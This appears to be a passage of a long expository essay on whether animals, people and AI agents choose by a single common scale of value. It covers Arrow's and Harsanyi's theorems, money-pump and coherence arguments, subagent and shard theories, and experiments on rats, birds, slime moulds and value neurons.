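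The cycle arises because two differences that are too small to count add up to one that does. A predator system that switches on at a fixed level of danger doesn't cause cycles, because the animal then judges each place separately. If it rules out any place with a safety below 1.5 and then picks the wettest one left, it prefers the stream to the bushes and both to the pool. This rule gives "safe enough" strict priority over water.

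Finally, the animal could move only when at least one system would gain and none would lose. Suppose the pool has 3 units of water and no food, and the bushes have 3 units of food and no water. The water system blocks a move from the pool to the bushes, and the food system blocks the reverse move, so the animal stays wherever it starts. This is a preferential gap, not indifference. If the animal were indifferent, a fourth unit of food at the bushes would be enough to make it leave the pool, but the water system would still block that move. The rule can't produce a cycle, since every move leaves some system better off and none worse off.

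### Arrow's theorem and modular learners

The economist Kenneth Arrow published a general result about such rules in 1951. He was concerned with voters, but his theorem applies equally to task systems. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two systems, and some rule turns the systems' rankings into one ranking for the whole animal. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings and always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
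- If every system prefers A to B, the animal prefers A to B.
- The animal's ranking of A and B depends only on how the systems rank A and B, whatever other options there are.
- No system is a dictator, meaning one whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails to be transitive, and unanimity fails to be complete. Strict priority makes the system at the top a dictator.

Awarding points for rank avoids these problems but breaks the condition about other options. Suppose the food and safety systems both rank four places A, B, C, D, while the water system ranks them B, C, D, A. If the four ranks earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C and D disappear and the two remaining ranks earn 1 and 0 points, A wins by 2 to 1. C and D could not win in the first case, because every system ranks them below B, but removing them changes the winner.

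Researchers had often designed methods for combining learning modules that share one goal. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) thought that modules with different and possibly conflicting goals were more realistic. In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, they used social choice theory to prove an impossibility result for applying the existing methods to such modules.

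The economist Amartya Sen later showed that adding magnitudes to rankings doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if each system's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Modular learners therefore don't escape the theorem just because their Q-values include magnitudes. If a rule sums the values, rescaling one system's values can change the choice, as Simpkins and Isbell found. A rule that gives the same answer on every scale can't use the size of one system's values relative to another's.

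Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as a scheduling problem in which the programmer explicitly states the trade-offs between subproblems. They built this approach into a programming language called A2BL. The approach works much like a common currency, because the programmer supplies the exchange rates that the separate rewards lack.

Arrow's theorem gives a designer a good reason to make values comparable, but an animal might do well enough without comparable values. Dictatorship is objectionable in an election because voters have interests of their own. If safety matters more than water in nearly every conflict an animal faces, always following the safety system does little harm. The animal's needs might also never produce the combinations of rankings that cause cycles, in which case majority voting would work too.

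### Harsanyi's route back to a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that leads from separate systems back to one scale. It builds on the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences over gambles. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. The other two are:

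- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough.

An animal that gives strict priority to safety violates continuity. It prefers a safe drink to staying safe and thirsty, and staying thirsty to being attacked by a predator, but it would refuse a drink that carried even the slightest chance of an attack.

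Harsanyi assumed that each system's preferences satisfy the four axioms, and that the whole animal's do too. He also assumed that they all use the same probabilities, and that the animal is indifferent between two gambles whenever every system is. It follows that the animal's utility is a weighted sum of the systems' utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

If the animal also prefers any gamble that is better for some system and worse for none, all the weights can be positive.

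A coin toss shows why other ways of combining the utilities fail. Suppose the stream gives the food and water systems a utility of 1 each. The alternative is a gamble in which heads gives food 2 and water 0, and tails gives food 0 and water 2. The gamble's expected utility is 1 for each system, so both systems are indifferent between the gamble and the stream, and the animal has to be indifferent too. An animal that multiplied the utilities would instead prefer the stream, because it would value the stream at 1 × 1 = 1 and the gamble at 0. For the animal to be indifferent in every such case, its utility has to be a weighted sum of the systems' utilities.

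So a designer who starts with coherent systems and wants a coherent whole ends up with the common-currency formula. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it leaves open how much risk a drink is worth. A designer who triples all of one system's values also has to divide its weight by three to keep the choices the same.

The assumptions are also stronger than they look. An animal that dies if it runs out of either food or water shouldn't be indifferent between the stream and the coin toss, because the stream keeps it alive and either result of the toss kills it.

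Systems that use Q-learning also violate the assumption of shared probabilities. At the fork in the path, for example, the food and water systems predicted that the animal would turn in different directions. Sarsa fits Harsanyi's theorem better, because all the systems learn about the same future.

Harsanyi also assumed that the whole animal's preferences satisfy the four axioms, so someone who doubts that an animal needs to be coherent can accept his theorem and still reject the weighted sum.

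### What inconsistency costs

Economists and behavioural psychologists disagree about how strict consistency has to be. Spurrett (2014) explains that economists worry that predictably inconsistent agents are open to exploitation and so would lose their influence on markets. This is largely why most economists prefer exponential discounting, in which every minute of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. Adding ten minutes to the wait for each of two rewards then reduces both values in the same proportion, so the preference between the rewards never reverses. Psychologists accept preference reversals because they fit the data, and regard an animal as consistent if its behaviour follows a predictable rule for seeking reward.

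The money pump shows that cyclical preferences can cause losses, but the size of those losses depends on how often the animal faces choices that form a cycle. The animal in the clearing has no one to trade with, but it loses three units of energy per lap if each leg of its circuit uses one. It stops circling once it drinks enough to change its needs, or if it has a bias towards staying where it is, like the persistence in the basal ganglia model. An animal that rarely meets three options that form a cycle may lose less energy by circling than it would use to compare them more carefully.

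In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and concluded that, under natural physiological limits, an optimal system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the whole has a single purpose. Internal conflict could therefore arise even if natural selection acted only on the whole, although such conflict seems maladaptive compared with a seamless decision-making process.

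An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose no part of an animal can receive signals of both thirst and scent. A water system bids 2 when thirst is strong and 0 when it is mild. A safety system bids 3 when the scent is strong and 1 when it is faint. The animal drinks if the water system's bid is higher, which happens only when thirst is strong and the scent is faint. That is the right policy in the clearing. When thirst and scent are both strong, the water system still bids 2 for a drink that would be bad for the animal, because its bid reflects only thirst. Lowering the bid wouldn't help, because the system has no information about when the scent is strong.

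This is a good reply to anyone who treats inner conflict as a sign of bad design. But it doesn't show that inconsistent choice is useful, because the animal in the example is perfectly consistent in its choices. The argument also depends on the limits, since the animal wouldn't need the conflict if one part could easily receive both signals.

*Selection processes for subagents* (2022) lists other pressures that might produce a system made of several agents. For example, selection for shallow circuits, which take few steps from input to output, may also favour modules that work in parallel. These hypotheses address how such a system could arise but not whether its choices would be consistent.

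### Whether an agent needs complete preferences

Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If the claim is true and advanced AI systems avoid dominated strategies, they will behave as though they had a single scale of value.

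Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The expected utility theorem describes which preferences are consistent with maximising expected utility, and does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Supporters of the claim therefore need an argument for completeness, and the obvious candidate is another money pump. Suppose an agent has the Fabergé egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the wedding album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

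Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it therefore keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices.

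One reader responded with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for every switch between two states of the world and that no one can pump money out of. If the agent would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 to state 3, then it would need compensation to go from state 3 back to state 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it only rules out cycles. As the reader acknowledged, it also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. They agreed on most of the substance but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

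The policy differs from a preference because the agent's choice between the album and the plain egg depends on its history. An agent that always keeps the album instead of taking the plain egg seems to prefer the album, but the same agent might take the egg if no one had ever offered it the dollar. The agent therefore has to remember what it has turned down. An agent with a fixed scale doesn't need that memory, which may be an advantage for a simple animal.

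*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical response to Gustafsson's book, points out, as Thornley does, that Gustafsson's money pumps for the axioms other than completeness presuppose complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore resist those arguments too, although the simple pump still works against the woman who swaps her drinks in a circle.

### Committees and the contracts they could make

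Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that we should expect an agent made of several parts to have gaps in its preferences. He described someone who prefers pepperoni pizza when they have pepperoni, and mushroom pizza when they have mushroom. A committee of two would behave this way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushroom, and both had to agree to any change. Wentworth showed that a large enough committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options.

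Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders make only exchanges that benefit them all, so the market doesn't waste resources. But its behaviour also depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and they never agree to redistribute it for its own sake. Two markets with the same prices can therefore later behave differently, and no single utility function describes them. Wentworth thought that human behaviour, which also depends heavily on its history, might similarly come from a committee of negotiating parts.

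He withdrew a central part of this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after another researcher persuaded him that the members of such a committee could do better by making a contract. In the new example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. They are then offered anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. One of them vetoes either swap, so they keep what they started with, and David averages 2 and John averages 1.5.

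Now suppose they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes. They get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David averages 2.5 and John averages 2. They have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, which both like less. They also now have a complete ranking of the three pizzas, with pepperoni first and mushroom last.

If they started with anchovy three-quarters of the time, this agreement would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because they would give up anchovy too often. They can fix this by drawing at random when they make the contract, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one in three. They then still have anchovy three-quarters of the time, and David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

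*Why Not Subagents?* concludes, from an intuitive sketch of the argument, that committees with gaps of this kind have an incentive to turn themselves into a single utility maximiser. The argument assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they look ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade. Real contracts also take effort to make, and economists have shown that private information can stop two rational people from agreeing on a trade that would benefit both.

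Natural selection or training could have the same effect as a contract between an animal's task systems by adjusting those systems beforehand. Humphrys's genetic algorithm did something like this when it adjusted the sizes of his robot's rewards for food and for avoiding predators.

The contract argument doesn't refute Thornley, because it concerns a committee that keeps its current option whenever its members disagree. When Thornley's agent has a preferential gap between two options, it may trade either one for the other. It could therefore swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni, without completing its preferences, but those preferences don't ensure that it would.

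### Coalitions and shards

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks theorists should treat agents as coalitions of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggested that an agent's goals might never merge into one, because agents usually have reason to protect their existing goals.

In 2025 Ngo also criticised the weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob want to form a single agent that will divide ten cakes between them. Each cares only about how many cakes they get and values every cake equally. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, giving her all ten is worth 6, an even split is worth 5, and giving Bob all ten is worth 4, so Alice gets everything. If the weights are equal, every division is worth 5, and a tiny incentive could decide who gets the cakes. No choice of weights favours a fair split. Each of them also has reason to lie about their utilities, and whoever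 does badly has reason to break the agreement. Ngo would prefer procedures that give the parties less reason to cheat, such as "I cut, you choose", and he thinks votes and auctions might serve a similar purpose inside an agent.

Critics replied that the example is weaker evidence than it seems. If every cake is worth the same to Alice, she should accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes, and none otherwise, so she has no reason to want an even split. If each extra cake is worth less than the one before, an even split already has the higher total utility. With utilities equal to the square root of the number of cakes, an even split is worth about 4.5 in total, and giving everything to one person is worth about 3.2. Ngo accepted these points but thought they relied on idealised bargaining, without lies or broken promises.

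Lies and broken promises are probably a smaller problem between systems in one body. The system that controls drinking can't leave the animal if its needs go unmet, and Sterelny argued that nothing in the body benefits from faking thirst. In W-learning, a system can't choose to exaggerate its bid, because a fixed formula sets the bid from the losses the system has experienced. Ngo's concern applies better to parts that can reason about how the others will respond.

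Another objection is that close cooperation makes the coalition hard to distinguish from a single agent. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, looks like one jellyfish but is a colony of specialised organisms, none of which can survive alone. A chess program can also pursue its goal very well without any subagents. Ngo answers that the coalition and single-agent pictures converge for an agent that plans almost perfectly, as the best chess programs do. He thinks an agent that plans less well needs parts that understand a problem in different ways, so that one part can warn that a clever plan will fail even if it can't find the flaw. He describes the theory as rough, and it doesn't yet predict which choices a coalition would make.

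In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how several values could arise from training. When an action brings reward, reinforcement strengthens the computations that led to it, mostly in similar situations. The agent therefore acquires many "shards" of value, each active in particular contexts, instead of one goal that it pursues everywhere. A child who has often enjoyed juice from the fridge might acquire a shard that influences her strongly in the kitchen and hardly at all at school.

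If this is right, a trained agent's choices might change from one context to the next. A single scale could still account for those choices, because the values on it can depend on context. In the weighted sum for the clearing, the value of water rises with thirst, and the animal is consistent as long as it always gives water the same value at the same level of thirst. Some sceptics also doubt that modelling a single mind as several agents is useful, since its parts may have different abilities and tendencies without having goals of their own.

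Context is a problem for a common currency only when it changes the choice without changing what the animal stands to gain or lose. Suppose an animal reaches the clearing twice, equally thirsty and in equal danger, with the same water and food on offer and the same distance to walk. If it goes to the pool when it arrives from the north and to the bushes when it arrives from the south, no fixed scale of need and danger can account for both choices.

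## Evidence from the choices of animals and people

If an animal chose by a fixed scale of value, its choices would depend only on what it stood to gain or lose. Rats have come close to this in the laboratory, but people, birds and even a slime mould have departed from it.

### Rats choosing between sugar and brain stimulation

Rats will work for pulses of electric current through an electrode in certain parts of the brain, and some will press a lever for them even if it means missing their only meal of the day. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, tested whether rats weigh this reward against an ordinary one.

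They first made the sugar reward resemble brain stimulation. A single response both obtains and consumes stimulation, so they used a tube that squirted concentrated sugar solution into the rat's mouth. Stimulation also never fills a rat up, so they drained the solution from its stomach through a second tube. The rat had two empty drinking spouts. Touching one brought the sugar, and touching the other brought a train of stimulation pulses. The sugar stayed the same, while the number of pulses varied from one two-minute trial to the next.

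One rat, which had gone 17 hours without food, nearly always took the sugar when the trains of stimulation were short and the stimulation when they were long. It worked for intermediate trains of 34 and 38 pulses when no sugar was available, but gave them up when it could have sugar instead. Shizgal and Conover argue that this rules out a categorical rule such as "take the stimulation whenever it is above a certain strength", because a rat following that rule would have taken the same trains in both cases.

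In their next experiment, one spout delivered a bundle of the sugar and a train of 43 pulses, and the other delivered only stimulation. The rat liked the 43-pulse train about as much as the sugar. It had needed 48 pulses to give up the sugar alone, and it now needed 68 to give up the bundle. Shizgal, in a later chapter also called *On the neural computation of utility*, reports that five of six rats preferred the bundle to the same stimulation alone. That preference is weak evidence by itself, since a rat could choose the bundle just because it contains something extra. The 20 additional pulses are better evidence, because they show the rat accepting more of one reward in place of another.

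The data fit a value for the bundle near the sum of its parts, but they don't prove that it was exactly the sum, because a pulse isn't a unit of value. If value rose in proportion to the number of pulses, a train of 68 would be worth only about 1.4 times as much as a train of 48. But rats won't work at all for very short trains. If value started from zero at 28 pulses and rose evenly from there, the two trains would be worth 40 and 20, and the bundle would be worth exactly twice as much as the sugar. According to work reviewed in *Neural basis of utility estimation* (Shizgal, 1997), the true curve rises quickly and then flattens.

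Shizgal and Conover also changed what the rats needed. Rats gave up stimulation for salt water after a diuretic had lowered their sodium, but not when their sodium was normal. When the stomach drain was closed, sugar lost its appeal within half an hour, and two rats came to prefer stimulation alone to the same stimulation with sugar. The value of the stimulation changed little in either case.

They concluded that bodily needs adjust the value of each good before the brain puts the goods on a common scale. If sodium loss changed values already on that scale, it would make sugar more attractive as well as salt. The weighted sum for the clearing has the same structure. But Shizgal notes that severe food restriction makes rats work for weaker stimulation, which shouldn't happen if hunger affects only the value of food.

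### From orderly choices to a scale inside the rat

These choices fit an ultimate currency. *Shizgal and Conover’s ‘Orderly choice’ argument and evidence* (2013), a post on Spurrett's blog, treats the proximal currency as a further step, which Shizgal and Conover call speculation. They take that step because two things can add up on a measuring device only if they share the property it measures. A pan balance can register a neutron and an electron together because both have mass, but a voltmeter can't because the neutron has no charge.

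The data don't exclude the possibility that a rat could make the same choices using three separate thresholds, accepting short trains when there was no sugar, longer ones when there was sugar, and still longer ones when the alternative was the bundle. But natural selection can't have set these thresholds, because rats didn't evolve with electrodes in their brains, so each rat would have had to learn them in the test chamber. A general scale that accepts signals from any reward seems the simpler explanation. Still, this evidence covers only two things that rats seek out, and a trade between something attractive and something dangerous is a harder case for a common currency.

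Trades between food and water are less flexible. Shizgal describes a method from economics in which a rat has a fixed number of lever presses to use, for example at 10 presses for a drop of water and 20 for a food pellet. The experimenter changes how many presses each good requires and adjusts the total so that the rat can still get the same amounts as before. If one good can replace the other, the rat should choose more of whichever now requires fewer presses relative to the other. Rats treat food and water as poor substitutes, and the amounts they choose hardly change when the relative number of presses does.

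This is a problem for a scale with fixed weights, but not for one on which each extra drop of water is worth less than the last, because a rat that has had enough water gains little from more, even when it is easy to get. Two separate systems that each keep one need near its target would produce the same choices.

### Third options that change people's preferences

Much of the evidence against fixed values comes from experiments that add a third option to a pair. Sripada illustrates one such effect with job candidates. The ratings below are invented, and they include a fourth candidate for a second effect:

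| Candidate | Personality | Work ethic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| S, similar to A | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| D, worse than A on both | 7 | 3 |

Suppose employers choosing between candidates A and B pick each half the time. When a third candidate, S, who is similar to A, joins the list, S takes choices mostly from A, so the shares become roughly 25 per cent for A, 25 for S and 50 for B. Employers now choose B twice as often as A, although neither candidate has changed. Psychologists call this the similarity effect.

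This result is weaker evidence against consistent values than it seems, because the share of employers choosing each candidate can't show that any one employer changed their mind about A and B. Every employer could be perfectly consistent, with half always caring more about personality and the other half always caring more about work ethic. S would then compete with A for the first group and take nothing from B.

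The decoy effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982, is harder to explain away. Candidate D is worse than A in both respects, but beats B on personality. Hardly anyone chooses D, yet adding D makes people more likely to choose A, whose share might rise from 50 to 60 per cent. No mixture of consistent employers could produce this rise, because any of them who picks A from all three must rank A above B, and so would also have picked A when D was absent. Among such employers, a new option can take choices from A but never add any, a condition known as regularity.

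Sripada cites the 1982 paper for the similarity effect, but its title refers to violations of regularity and of "the similarity hypothesis". In the similarity effect, adding an option that is similar to A and about as good makes A less likely to be chosen. Adding a similar but inferior option has the opposite effect. In a third effect, the compromise effect, an option becomes more likely to be chosen when a more extreme alternative makes it the middle choice.

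### Jays, bees and a slime mould

Animals show some of the same patterns when they forage. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported on grey jays choosing between one raisin a short way down a tube, two further down, and three further still. The birds preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but they didn't prefer one to three. A jay that ignored a difference of one raisin but not a difference of two would choose this way. The same kind of rule produced the cycle between the bushes, the stream and the pool. Sharoni Shafir had earlier found intransitive preferences in some honeybees choosing between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Other experimenters have found that adding a third option can change the preferences of bees, jays and hummingbirds between the first two.

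Some of these results may reflect hunger rather than inconsistency. Unlike people, who can be told about the options, animals have to learn about them by sampling, and sampling a poor option leaves them with less food. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik tested this with starlings in 2004. A decoy changed the birds' choices when it also changed their energy reserves, and the effect disappeared when the reserves were equal. Hunger doesn't explain every case, but an apparent context effect in animals is convincing only if the experimenter has controlled what the animals ate.

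The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no brain or nerves. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it foods of different quality and put some of the food in brighter places, because the mould avoids light. Its preferences between pairs of options were transitive, but they changed when a third option was available.

Context effects therefore don't depend on anything peculiar to brains. The slime mould also made transitive choices, trading food against light in an orderly way without a nervous system to represent utility. It might have a chemical equivalent of a common currency. But if local reactions in different parts of the cell are enough to explain its choices, orderly trade-offs are weaker evidence for a scale of value than Shizgal and Conover took them to be.

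### When choosing in a circle is optimal

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that natural selection can favour intransitive choices. Their argument assumes that an animal's options will remain available in the future, so its best choice now depends on which options it could fall back on later.

An invented example shows how this works. An animal needs four units of food within two days or it starves, and it can rest safely once it has them. It knows of three feeding sites:

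- The marsh provides four units a day, but predators there kill one visitor in ten.
- The field provides two units a day, and the daily risk of death is 6 per cent.
- The hedge is safe, but provides four units on half of all days and nothing on the rest.

Only two of the sites are available at a time, and the same two are available on both days.

| Sites available | Best place to start | Chance of survival | Chance if it starts at the other |
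|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh and field | Marsh | 90% | 88% |
| Field and hedge | Field | 88% | 75% |
| Marsh and hedge | Hedge | 95% | 90% |

The animal prefers the marsh to the field, the field to the hedge, and the hedge to the marsh. It prefers the hedge to the marsh because the marsh is a good backup. If the hedge has no food on the first day, the animal can still get all four units from the marsh on the second. The field provides only two, which isn't enough to save an animal that found no food on the first day.

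The cycle is compatible with a single currency, since the animal maximises its chance of survival throughout. But the sites have no fixed values. Starting at the hedge gives a 75 per cent chance of survival when the alternative is the field and 95 per cent when it is the marsh. An observer who recorded only the first choices would wrongly conclude that the animal had no common scale.

This explanation doesn't easily apply to job candidates. An inferior applicant whom nobody intends to hire provides no backup, so the decoy effect probably has to be explained by how people compare options.

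### Comparing options under one goal at a time

Walasek and Brown propose covering values instead of a universal scale. A covering value is the standard that matters for a particular choice. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* gives the example of a university choosing between two academics. One has an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The h-index measures how widely other researchers cite an academic's work. The university can easily pick the better researcher or the better teacher, but according to Walasek and Brown, no higher scale determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

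Traits can be traded off against each other within a covering value, such as teaching quality. Suppose that one standard deviation of extraversion improves someone's teaching by 0.7 of a standard deviation, and the same amount of conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate who is one standard deviation higher than another on extraversion and one lower on conscientiousness should then teach better by 0.3 of a standard deviation. If the two weights were reversed for research, the same candidate would be worse at it by 0.3. A university could therefore prefer this candidate when its goal was teaching and the other when its goal was research, without being inconsistent.

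Walasek and Brown explain context effects by proposing that a third option may bring a different goal to mind. An experimenter who asks people to choose between phones or flats usually doesn't tell them which goal matters. Walasek and Brown would expect the effects to vanish if the experimenter told people choosing a phone that only battery life counted.

When several covering values matter at once, a person can choose by one of them or count how many each option wins. Counting alone can produce reversals. In Walasek and Brown's example, three flats are ranked on seven attributes. The first flat comes top on three attributes and the other two come top on two each, so the first wins. If the second flat is no longer available, the third also comes top on the second's two attributes and beats the first by four to three.

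A count that uses only ranks can also produce the decoy effect. Suppose the job candidates are ranked separately on personality and work ethic, and each ranking counts as a vote. With only A and B, each candidate comes first once, so they tie. When D is added, the personality ranking is A, D, B and the work ethic ranking is B, A, D. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1, A wins with 3 points to B's 2. The Voting Agent Model of Preferences, which Bergner, Oppenheimer and Detre published in 2019, works in a similar way. With suitable scoring rules, it produces the similarity, decoy and compromise effects. But Walasek and Brown acknowledge that its rankings come from underlying utilities, so the model still involves a common currency.

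Some direct evidence counts against a single common scale of value. In experiments on flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, some participants had the option of answering that they "cannot compare" two flats. They chose it almost 20 per cent of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. In other experiments, the amount people would pay to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had been given, which is surprising if money and pain have stable places on one scale. Neither finding is conclusive. People might be unable to report a comparison that their brains still make, and the price they put on pain relief could shift because they judge money relative to what they have.

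The larger difficulty is that covering values are hard to observe. Shizgal and Conover's rats traded sugar against brain stimulation, which looks like a counterexample, but a defender could reply that both fell under one covering value. Without an independent way to tell which covering value is active, a defender can make almost any trade-off or reversal fit the theory. Walasek and Brown accept that their assumption makes everyday choice harder to study.

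### Values assembled during the decision

Sripada replies that context effects refute only an *axiomatic* common currency, such as the utility function of expected utility theory, which summarises consistent preferences and doesn't exist without them. A *mechanistic* currency is a quantity in the mind that produces preferences. The process that builds it can be noisy and sensitive to context, so the preferences may be inconsistent.

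The distinction resembles the one between ultimate and proximal currencies, but it concerns consistency more directly. Sripada's main example of a mechanistic currency is multi-attribute decision field theory, a mathematical model of how people deliberate. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Attention settles at random on one attribute, such as personality.
2. The person compares each option with the others on that attribute. An option's advantage is its rating minus the average rating of the others.
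3. The person adds this advantage, plus some random noise, to a running total for the option.
4. Attention moves again, and the process repeats until one total is high enough.

When the choice is only between A and B, each moment of attention to personality adds 4 to A's total and subtracts 4 from B's. Each moment of attention to work ethic does the reverse. If the chooser is equally likely to attend to either attribute, each candidate is chosen half the time.

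When S joins them, the advantages change:

| Attention on | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | +1.9 | −4.1 | +2.2 |
| Work ethic | −1.9 | +4.1 | −2.2 |

For simplicity, suppose the person decides after five moments of attention instead of waiting for a total to reach a threshold. If three moments went to work ethic and two to personality, B's total is 4.1 and the others are negative, so B wins unless the noise is large. If three went to personality, A has 1.9, S has 2.2 and B has −4.1. A and S are so close that noise determines which one wins. Work ethic gets most of the attention half the time, so B's share of the choices stays at about half while A and S split the rest, which is the similarity effect.

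The fluctuating attention is essential. Each candidate's ratings add up to 12. If each candidate had a fixed value of 12 plus independent noise, each would win a third of the time, and S would take as many choices from B as from A.

This simple version doesn't produce the decoy effect, so the published theory adds a mechanism in which more similar options inhibit each other more strongly. An inferior decoy tends to build up a negative total, which makes its inhibition negative and so boosts the option it resembles. The addition works mathematically, but it follows less naturally from shifting attention than the similarity effect does.

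### What the reply keeps and what it gives up

Sripada is right that context effects do not disprove a common currency. In decision field theory, points for personality and points for work ethic go into the same running total. This total is a common scale, yet it produces inconsistent choices.

But consistency was one of the main reasons to believe in a common scale, and it depended on each option having a fixed value. In decision field theory, options share a unit of value, but the value of each depends on which others are available. In the example, a moment of attention to personality is worth 4 to A when B is the only rival and 1.9 when S is there too.

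The reply also weakens Shizgal and Conover's argument from orderly choice. If disorderly choices are just as compatible with a common scale, neither result tests whether such a scale exists. The evidence can still support or undermine a particular model, such as decision field theory.

Sripada's account keeps some of the advantages of a common scale. The agent still doesn't need a separate rule for every pair of options, and it can evaluate a candidate it has never met. Its choices also become more reliable as the options differ more in value. If B's ratings were 7 and 12, B would lose little when the agent attended to personality and gain a great deal when it attended to work ethic, so adding S would rarely matter. Context effects should therefore be largest between options that are nearly equal in value, where a mistake does the least harm. That may be why, as Walasek and Brown report,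 there is little evidence that incoherent choices damage people's wealth, health or happiness. Efficient coding, which Spurrett describes, has a similar consequence. Extra low-value options compress the represented difference between the better ones, so people should confuse options that were already close.

### Choices that would separate the architectures

Many choice patterns fit both architectures. Walasek and Brown discuss a heuristic that uses only the attribute on which the options differ most. Suppose A beats B by 5 on one attribute and loses by 3 on the other. The heuristic selects A, and so does adding up the differences. With two options and two equally weighted attributes, the two methods always agree apart from ties, because the larger difference determines the sign of the total. An experimenter who used only such pairs would find apparent evidence of adding in people who used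 only the heuristic. The heuristic is also a problem for opponents of a common scale, because it requires comparing the sizes of differences in unlike attributes.

Telling people which one goal counts wouldn't distinguish covering values from decision field theory either, because B drops out in both accounts if attention stays on personality. A better experiment would tell people that both attributes count and give them the exchange rate, for example that one point of teaching is worth seven points of h-index. On Walasek and Brown's account, the context effects should then disappear, because people would have a single covering value. On Sripada's account, some of the effects should remain, because attention would still wander between the attributes.

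Researchers could also test whether adding a third option can reverse a preference between two options that are far apart in overall value. If it can, a change of goal would explain the reversal better than noise around a common total.

For animals, the most useful test may be whether their rates of exchange between rewards are consistent. Suppose a rat that is short of both food and sodium is indifferent between sugar and a train of 43 pulses of stimulation, and between salt water and a train of 60. If all three rewards are on one scale, the rat should choose the salt water over the sugar the first time it is offered both. If separate systems had instead learned a threshold for each conflict with stimulation, they would have no threshold for this new conflict, and the rat could choose either reward. The experimenter would have to look at the first few choices, before the rat could learn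 a third threshold, and use rewards whose equivalents in pulses are far enough apart that ordinary noise and context effects couldn't reverse the order.

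## Value signals in the brain, for choosing or for learning

Because animals with different architectures can make the same choices, neuroscientists have looked for a scale of value inside the brain. They have found signals in many parts of the brain that rise and fall with value. The function of these signals is harder to determine, because an animal needs to predict reward both to learn and to choose.

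### Neurons that track expected reward

In 1999 Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher recorded from neurons in the monkey parietal cortex that link vision to movement and fire before the eyes move towards a particular place. The monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two lights, and Platt and Glimcher varied how much juice each light brought and how likely each was to be the rewarded one. A neuron fired more before the same eye movement when the expected amount of juice for looking at that light was higher relative to the other light. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, treat this experiment as the start of neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices.

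Relative value here means an option's share of the total value. If one light is worth 3 drops of juice on average and the other 1, the first light's share is three-quarters, and it stays three-quarters if both amounts double. A neuron that followed this share exactly would fire no faster after the doubling, so its signal could help the monkey choose between the lights, but not decide whether either was worth missing a meal for. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, also note that value often modulates cells whose main response is to a sight or a movement. Such cells could direct attention towards better targets without serving as a general measure of worth.

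Later work concentrated on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain behind the eyes. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups of neurons there in monkeys that choose between amounts of two juices. "Offer value" cells track the value of one offer, "chosen juice" cells track which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells track the value of the offer it picks.

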